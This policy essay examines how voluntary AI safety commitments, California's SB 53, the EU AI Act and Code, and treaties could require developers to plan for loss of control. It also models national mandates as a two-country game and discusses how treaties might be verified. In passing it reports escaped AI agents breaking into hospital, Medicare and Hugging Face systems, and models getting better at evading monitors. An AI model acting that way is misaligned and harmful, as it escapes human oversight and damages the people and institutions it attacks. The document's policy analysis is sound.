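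The ministers also hoped to propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) described this as the first time that countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. The Paris summit produced none. The companies had promised in Seoul that their own thresholds would align with any relevant international agreement their home governments had joined, but without an agreement on thresholds, each company still chooses its own.

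In October 2023, the G7 countries wrote a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, the Hiroshima code. In it, they ask developers to adopt and disclose risk management policies and to pay attention to models that copy themselves or train other models. The G7 intended companies to follow the code while governments worked on more lasting rules. Since 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published companies' own accounts of how they apply it. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. Readers can compare the accounts but have to rely on what each company reports about itself.

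Later meetings have paid less attention to loss of control. India's summit in February 2026 was mostly about access to AI and its economic benefits. Companies there made new pledges about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. The panel can summarise evidence but may not prescribe policy. For instance, it could report that models are getting better at evading monitors, but it could not recommend that countries require developers to plan for this.

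In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Either government can warn the other about an escaped agent only if it knows about the escape. In the July attack, the developer did not notice for days. The channel therefore gives both governments a reason to require incident reports from their developers, and perhaps monitoring good enough to produce those reports.

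### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. It adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024, and countries outside Europe can join the convention. Article 16 requires each party to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems. These must include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. Mobile World Live's *Nations sign first legally binding AI treaty* notes that countries must also consider whether some uses of AI need a ban or a moratorium. A law requiring developers to write risk management plans would be an obvious way to carry out Article 16.

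Such a law would not be the only way to comply. Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη* explains that countries can take legislative "or other" measures, in proportion to how severe and likely a risk is. A government could therefore argue that official guidance and existing laws are enough.

The convention concerns effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not name loss of control. A government could include loss of control as a threat to people's lives, but it could also carry out the article in good faith while considering only biased decisions and surveillance. The convention also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Governments and developers could therefore dispute whether the exemption covers a test like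 OpenAI's in July, as they could under the EU AI Act.

Countries also have some choice about how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's obligations to them, while Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU will use the AI Act to apply the obligations to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, so European developers probably gained no new duties when the EU ratified. The EU's declaration also does not address the weakest point in the Act's coverage, which is models that a company uses only internally and outside Europe.

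The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), after the European Parliament had voted 455 to 101 in favour. By 23 October, none of the other 20 signatories had ratified it, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. The convention takes effect, and becomes binding on those that have ratified it, about three months after five signatories have done so, at least three of them member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so as of 23 October four more ratifications were needed, at least three of them from member states.

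### The Seoul promises as a test case

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the voluntary text that most resembles a planning law. Sixteen companies signed them on 21 May 2024 and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists all the promises in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The table compares the main ones with the requirements of California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice.

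| Promise in Seoul | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Publish it and follow it | Send it to the AI Office and follow it; publish a summary only where necessary |
| Assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Describe reviews before release and before extensive internal use | Run lighter tests during development and a full assessment before release |
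| Set thresholds for intolerable risk, with examples | Describe thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Define measurable tiers, including for loss of control |
| Do not develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards can't keep the risk below the threshold | No equivalent | Do not proceed while the risk is unacceptable |
| Secure unreleased weights | Describe how | Take specific measures, such as encryption, or equivalent ones |
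| Explain how outsiders take part in assessments, if at all | Describe how it uses outside assessors | Generally use outside evaluators |
| Publish reasons for changes in approach | Publish and justify material changes within 30 days | Explain changes to the AI Office within five business days |

California thus requires developers to write about the subjects of most of the promises, but it left out the strongest one. Suppose a signatory's tests show that its monitoring misses so many of a new agent's harmful attempts that the risk exceeds the company's own threshold, and it releases the agent anyway. The company has broken its Seoul promise, but nobody can penalise it for that. It has broken California law only if it repeated the promise in its framework, because SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If it signed the EU Code, it has plainly failed to follow the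 Code, and the Commission could use that failure in a case under the AI Act.

Both laws also added requirements that the companies had not promised to meet. The Seoul text mentions "severe risks" without naming any, so a company could leave out loss of control and still claim to have kept its commitment. SB 53 and the Code both name loss of control, although a plan under SB 53 needs to cover only cases that could cause mass harm. Both also require developers to report certain incidents, whereas the Seoul text doesn't mention incident reporting.

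The Code calls for less public disclosure than the Seoul pledge. The companies pledged to publish their frameworks, except for details that are risky to release or commercially sensitive, whereas signatories of the Code may share the full document only with officials. SB 53 requires publication, but it doesn't require developers to consult trusted outsiders, including governments where appropriate, when setting thresholds, as the companies also promised in Seoul.

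The pledge and the laws also apply to different companies. Magic, a small American start-up, signed the pledge and published a plan, but it is probably far below SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed, yet the AI Act would cover any of their models that poses systemic risk and is on the European market.

SB 53 shares a weakness with the pledge, because both let a developer lower its own standards as long as it gives reasons. The companies warned in Seoul that their approaches might "evolve in the future". When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it arguably gave up part of what it had agreed to in Seoul, but it could also claim that its approach had evolved. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Frequent changes make it hard to hold the company to any particular sentence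 in its policy, though they aren't necessarily bad, since a plan should improve as tests do.

### Who kept the promises

The pledge probably made some companies publish plans that they would otherwise have written later or not at all. In September 2024, four months after the summit, four companies had a published plan, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). The number has since risen to 12 of the 20 signatories. The companies also knew that Europe was preparing binding rules, so the pledge doesn't explain the whole increase.

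Six signatories published nothing, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: the Chinese companies 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu, France's Mistral, the American company Inflection, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's plan is about AI that runs on devices such as phones. Although Mistral did not keep its voluntary promise, it has signed the EU Code, which is binding and would require it to give the AI Office a framework for any model with systemic risk.

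The promise required more than publishing on time. Shortly after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of it.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gave the 12 published plans low marks, with a median of 18% in the current version of their review. Some of the gaps they found concern things that the companies had specifically promised:

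- The companies agreed that it should be possible to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they accept, and many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure.
- They committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not control the risk. Most plans instead use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like a pause, and often leave unclear who makes the decision.
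- They promised to explain changes publicly. The reviewers found commitments that had become weaker without a clear justification.

xAI provides an example of such weakening. The draft of its plan contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability.

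Loss of control is among the worst-covered subjects. Stelling and colleagues call the safeguards against it "vastly underdeveloped" and report that companies mostly describe research they would like to do. Cohere excludes autonomy and self-replication because it considers the research on them immature. That view is defensible, but a developer could use it to avoid planning for a danger until someone else has proved that the danger is real.

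The scores have limitations. The reviewers gave credit for having a threshold even if it was much too high. SaferAI, which ran the review, also helped write the plan of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Results depend heavily on what a reviewer counts. Meta scored 21% in this review but 5% on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers other safety practices. Google DeepMind scored 20% on both.

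An older set of promises had similar results. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI got 83%, but the average was 52%, and only 17% for securing model weights. The scores are based on what companies disclose, and companies have good reasons to keep their security measures secret, so the true figure for securing weights is probably higher. Outsiders can't tell by how much, because the companies haven't given them a way to check.

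### From promise to legal duty

A legislature can write an international commitment directly into law. After the Bletchley summit, European negotiators copied the declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control" into recital 110 of the AI Act. South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024 and that December passed its AI Basic Act, whose planning duty resembles the first of the Seoul promises but does not require publication or thresholds. The Korean parliament had been working on AI bills for years, so the summit was at most one influence.

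California's law followed less directly from the international commitments. In SB 53, the legislature noted that some developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but their reporting was not consistent enough. People also carried ideas between the two processes. Tino Cuéllar, who co-led California's expert group, had earlier praised the Seoul commitments in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

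A legislature can easily copy the companies' commitments into law, but it would copy their flaws too. The companies drafted or negotiated these commitments knowing that no court would enforce them, so they could safely include phrases such as "as appropriate". A legislature that keeps those phrases creates a duty that a developer can hardly break. If it removes them, the industry can fairly object that it never agreed to the stricter wording. The legislature is entitled to pass the stricter law anyway, but it can't then present it as just a formal version of what everyone had already accepted.

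Another route is a clause that requires developers or officials to take account of international practice. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If safety institutes in several countries agreed that a developer should stage at least 200 attacks on its monitoring before using an agent widely, California would not need to amend SB 53 to make developers describe how they deal with that practice. But a developer could write that it considers such practices case by case. The AI Act instead requires officials to take international approaches into account when they help to draw up a code of practice. This has more effect, because signatories have to follow whatever the officials adopt into the code.

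Such clauses allow the content of a plan to improve without a new vote. Their drawback, as under the EU Code, is that the industry helps decide what counts as best practice.

Technical standards can have the strongest legal effect, because a company that meets the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the legal requirements they cover (the "presumption of conformity"). European standards bodies often adopt standards from international organisations such as ISO. Once they have adopted an ISO standard and the Commission has published a reference to it, meeting that standard can serve as proof of compliance across the EU. An official who thought a company was careless despite meeting the standard would have to rebut the presumption.

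No harmonised standard for the most capable models exists yet. The existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep improving, but a company could be certified without ever testing whether its model can evade a monitor. If a future standard were equally general and officials accepted it as proof of compliance, developers could satisfy a demanding law by meeting much weaker requirements. SB 53 avoids this danger because it does not presume that a developer who meets a standard has complied with the law, but this also leaves Californian developers less certain whether they have done enough.

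### Do voluntary promises delay laws?

Several people who welcomed the Seoul commitments wanted laws to follow. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, said in the UK government press release that the pledge would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, expected the pledge to lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

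In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, called for governments to agree on firm international limits, or "red lines", for AI by the end of 2026. They suggested, for example, banning systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them. The deadline is weeks away, and governments have not reached an agreement. Burnham wants countries to take up his proposed guardrails in 2027, after that deadline.

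The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and Western countries. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants asked governments to require safety assurances from frontier developers and to agree on internationally verifiable red lines. The first request matters more for planning laws because a government can meet it without a treaty. It also shows that some Chinese scientists support a legal duty, even though China has no such duty.

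Critics worry that voluntary promises, contrary to Bengio's hope, let governments put off legislation. A minister can announce an agreement that makes the companies look responsible, and the pressure for a law goes away. Britain, which still has no law requiring developers to plan for loss of control, fits this description. At Bletchley, four developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. By April 2024, three had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). When the magazine asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, the ministry answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

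But other governments signed the same declarations and legislated anyway. The EU, South Korea and three American states have all passed laws since Bletchley. Existing company plans probably made this easier, because legislators could point to one when a company claimed that writing a plan was impossible. A company also has a much harder time opposing a duty to publish something already on its website. Britain was reluctant to regulate even before the first summit, so it might have had no law without the promises either.

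The most likely explanation is that voluntary promises help governments that already want to legislate and give the others an excuse not to. Governments could weaken that excuse by agreeing beforehand on what they will do if companies break their promises. In Seoul, for example, they could have promised to introduce a bill if any of the companies missed the deadline for publishing a plan. Mistral missed it, which would have been enough to require a bill.

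## Can a national mandate work if other countries do not follow?

Suppose one country imposes a strict planning duty and its rivals do not. Its developers fall behind or move abroad because they have to spend months on tests and monitoring that foreign competitors skip. Then a foreign developer loses control of an AI agent, which breaks into the computer systems of hospitals and power companies in the strict country, despite the precautions its own developers took.

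AI developed in one country can harm people in another, as when an American company's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026. But a national mandate can still reduce the danger. If two countries' developers are equally dangerous and one country makes its own safe, it halves the danger to its own people. Whether that is worth falling behind other countries depends on how large the danger is and how far behind the country falls.

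### A game with two countries

A two-country game with invented numbers shows how these quantities interact. Each country either imposes the mandate or lets its developers race, and both score 0 if both impose it. A country that races alone gains 4 points from getting ahead, while the other loses 6 because companies and experts that leave may never come back. Each country that races also creates a 2% chance of a loss of control in which both countries would lose 100 points each, an average loss of 2 points per country.

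| | B imposes the mandate | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A imposes the mandate | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −8, B: +2 |
| A races | A: +2, B: −8 | A: −4, B: −4 |

A scores higher by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and score −4, although both would prefer 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI companies, none of which can risk slowing down alone.

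If the risk from each racing country is 5% instead of 2%, neither country wants to abandon a shared mandate, because doing so now scores −1. But a country that has the mandate alone scores −11, against −10 if it races too. Both countries may therefore end up with a mandate, or neither, depending on how much they trust each other. Each should impose the mandate if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. At a risk of 7%, each does better with the mandate even if the other races.

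A less burdensome duty has the same effect as a higher risk. Suppose the risk is still 2%, but a country gains only 1 point by racing alone and loses only 1.5 by having the mandate alone. Each country then does better with the mandate, whatever the other does. This matters because much of the argument about AI races concerns halting development, which is far more burdensome than a duty to plan, test and report.

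Verification can help even when countries are still tempted to cheat. In the original game, a country that secretly ignores a shared mandate scores +2 if nobody notices. If the other country catches it and immediately drops its own mandate, both score −4. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below one in three.

The game's weakest assumption is that a mandate removes the risk. If a mandate only halves a 5% risk, each country gives up 4 points of advantage to avoid 2.5 points of risk, so both go back to racing. Nobody has shown that SB 53 has made any developer safer, so a government could reasonably doubt that it would gain much by copying that law.

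*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller model, in which two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and it allows the loss from a catastrophe to exceed anything the winner could gain. A pause becomes stable if the states fear losing control enough, and less fear is needed if winning is worth less or if neither state is sure that superintelligence is possible. The states are most tempted to race when they are level. In one case, which the symmetrical game above leaves out, the leader pauses out of fear and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a pause.

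*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also argues that countries mainly face a problem of trust. An AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when people are most likely to lose control of it. But governments act on what they believe, and American officials mostly talk about the advantage. President Trump says that "whoever wins AI, wins", and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The American public is more worried. In an October poll cited in josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

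### How much time a leader can spare

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. A single three-month delay would therefore have preserved the American lead, though by only about a month when the gap was narrowest, while a year's delay would usually have erased it.

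The gap may have changed since. In September the newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judged that China was so far behind that Western companies could slow down and still keep their lead. China also has much less computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and attributed only 1.12 million of them, about 6%, to China, though the owners of many others are unknown.

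Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models, and an American mandate could not make anyone recall those copies. But some developers who are behind improve their models by training them on the leaders' outputs, so slower progress in America would probably slow those developers too.

### What market access can do

A country without frontier developers can still regulate those that want its customers. Companies often follow strict EU rules everywhere because that costs less than running two versions of a product, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels Effect". Planning duties should fit this pattern, since a developer trains a model once and sells it in many countries, so tests done for Europe also cover the model sold elsewhere. But safeguards that operate during use are easier to limit to one region.

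The evidence partly supports the view that a national mandate can work even if other countries do not follow. OpenAI wrote a single framework for California and the EU, and most of the leading American developers signed the EU's Code of Practice.

Companies have also withheld products. In 2024, Meta did not release new image-processing Llama models in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. That dispute was largely about personal data, so it is weak evidence of how burdensome a safety plan would be. In the research Smith cites, 11% of releases were late or missing in the EU, which means about nine in ten arrived on time.

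Two Italian cases show that a country's power to influence foreign developers through market access depends on how much they want its customers. When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI withdrew the service, made changes and returned within about a month. DeepSeek apparently did not want Italian customers enough to do the same. In January 2025, it told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but people could still download the model's weights.

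Moving abroad is a poor way to escape such laws. The AI Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. SB 53's definition of a developer does not require an office in California either, although a company with no business there could challenge the state's right to regulate it. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California pork rule that mostly affected farmers in other states, but that rule applied to sales inside California, whereas SB 53's duties on internal use do not depend on a sale.

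### A model used only abroad

The hardest case is a model that a foreign company trains and uses only in its own laboratory. It is not on the EU market, and nobody in the EU uses its output, so the AI Act probably does not apply. If the model's agents broke into a German hospital's computers, German prosecutors could open a case, because countries may claim jurisdiction over foreign conduct that harms them. But under international law, the prosecutors could not search the laboratory without the other government's consent. A fine would work only if the company had customers or assets within their reach.

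Governments that control essential supplies could also require buyers of advanced chips to follow a risk management plan, which would cover even a model that never leaves its laboratory. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that one Dutch company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three companies make the memory those chips need.

The United States already uses chips in this way for a different purpose. On 16 November 2026 it tightened limits on China's access to them, including through overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But Bessent also said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the chips they could still get because they are trying to build their own. Conditions on chip sales would not influence companies that have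 stopped buying them.

### Calls to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports. They did not ask for a pause. The signatories, who soon numbered more than 1,200, argue that no company or country can slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They concede that the tools do not exist yet, so they are asking for research and diplomacy first.

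Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building its successors and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet. He proposes first placing outside evaluators inside each company. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of AI development. Such agreements between competitors can break antitrust law, so he wants governments to permit them. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

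Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it well. But he also wants to keep China behind through chip controls and protection against model theft, which gives Chinese leaders a reason to suspect his motives. Alberto reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development. *The New Indian Express* argues that, in Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard stops racing when it fears disaster more, and that cutting off its chips does not increase that fear. That conclusion seems hasty, because the gap between the countries also affects the laggard's chance of winning. Still, sharing evidence about incidents would do more than chip controls to convince China that the danger is real.

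Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good argument for having legislatures set the rules. In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier. The first three resemble duties in existing laws and bills. The speed limits and pacing measures would go well beyond a planning duty, and a country acting alone would lose the most time by adopting them.

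The US administration has refused to slow development. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow anything to "control or stifle" the technology, although he admitted it had "some bad elements" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). But his government has delayed individual models. Over the summer it used export controls against Anthropic, and OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). So the administration will intervene against a model it considers dangerous, but it rejects standing rules for all developers.

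In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI, and Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", but neither statement obliges developers to do anything. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xi's remark from the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

### Four ways to join national laws together

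The easiest measure is to recognise another country's audits and reports as equivalent. Developers would then write one report for several governments. This would make each mandate cheaper and therefore easier to keep, as in the game. SB 53 already lets Californian officials accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal rules are at least as strict.

Aviation shows both the value and the danger of countries recognizing each other's safety approvals. American and European regulators long relied on each other's certification of aircraft, but after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Europe's regulator did its own review before letting the plane fly again. Governments could sensibly accept a foreign audit of whether a developer followed its plan, since that mostly means checking records. They should be slower to accept a foreign judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable,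 because if every country had to accept every other's judgement, developers would seek approval from the most lenient one.

Countries can also share incident reports without the same laws. Governments adopted a convention on early notice of nuclear accidents just five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, and the Soviet Union joined. Sweden had detected the radiation before Moscow announced the accident, much as Hugging Face noticed its attackers before OpenAI did. The new US-China channel for AI incidents could work like that convention. Bessent also expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared reports would give both governments the same evidence about the risk, and in the game a higher perceived risk makes mandates more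 stable.

A legislature could also pass duties that tighten automatically when other countries adopt them. For example, it could require plans and incident reports now, and require official approval of each large training run once countries with 80% of the world's advanced chips have the same rule. This suits a situation in which each country would impose the mandate if it trusted the others to do so, because no country would have to adopt the more burdensome requirement first.

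The EU set a similar condition in its climate policy. In 2007 it promised to cut its emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It never moved to the 30% target. Governments can disagree about what counts as comparable, and a rival could pass a strict law but not enforce it. Someone outside both governments therefore needs to decide when such a condition has been met.

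A binding treaty with verification deals with false promises most directly, but it is the hardest option to achieve. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether a country's declarations are both correct and complete. For a planning duty, correctness means that declared developers do what they report, which inspectors could check with access to staff, records and models. Completeness means that nobody is training a powerful model in secret, which is much harder to establish.

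Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements. They expect that inspectors could watch chips in declared data centres and track new chips from the factory, even if dangerous models come to need fewer chips. They think finding hidden chips will be the first of these tasks to become impossible. Epoch AI has located data centres containing only 15% of the advanced chips it counted, although it searched only for large sites. Satellites reliably spot data centres above 10 megawatts. A site of that size can hold about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which at typical efficiency could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about a month and California's 10^26 in about ten months. A data centre slightly too small for satellites to find reliably could therefore train a model that both laws are meant to cover.

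Chips that report their own location would help governments check each other's compliance, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that secure versions were at least two years away. Until then, governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still to verify. Amodei takes the nuclear arms talks of the 1970s as his model, but those capped missiles, which satellites could count. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. The nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. A first AI treaty might likewise cover only what inspectors can check, such as whether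 each country has a planning law, whether its known developers submit to audits and whether it passes on incident reports.

### National law as the way to carry out a treaty

Supporters of a national mandate reply that even a perfect treaty would need national law, because the governments that sign it would still have to order the companies that train the models to keep records, admit inspectors and stop when necessary. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) draws a similar distinction, arguing that a national government can stop a race between companies but that stopping one between countries takes international coordination.

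The history of chemical weapons supports this reply. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but Congress did not pass the law needed to apply it to private companies until October 1998, and international inspections of American industrial plants began only in 2000. If an AI treaty took three years to carry out, developers would release several generations of models in the meantime. A country that already has definitions, trained auditors and a working regulator could start much sooner.

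The reply is weaker for existing laws. SB 53 gives officials no right to inspect a laboratory and no power to halt a training run, so a treaty that required either would need a new statute. The EU is closer because the Commission can evaluate and restrict models, though only those the AI Act covers. National preparation also doesn't persuade a rival to sign. Trump could reject a treaty even if California were ready to carry it out, and if a law had already driven developers abroad, the treaty would have less to regulate at home.

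A legislature can still write a planning law with a later treaty in mind. The law could let officials share incident reports and audit findings with trusted foreign regulators, and require developers to keep records of large training runs that an inspector could check years later. Neither measure would slow a developer much relative to its competitors. If American developers started keeping such records only after a treaty came into force, inspectors would be unable to check earlier training runs.
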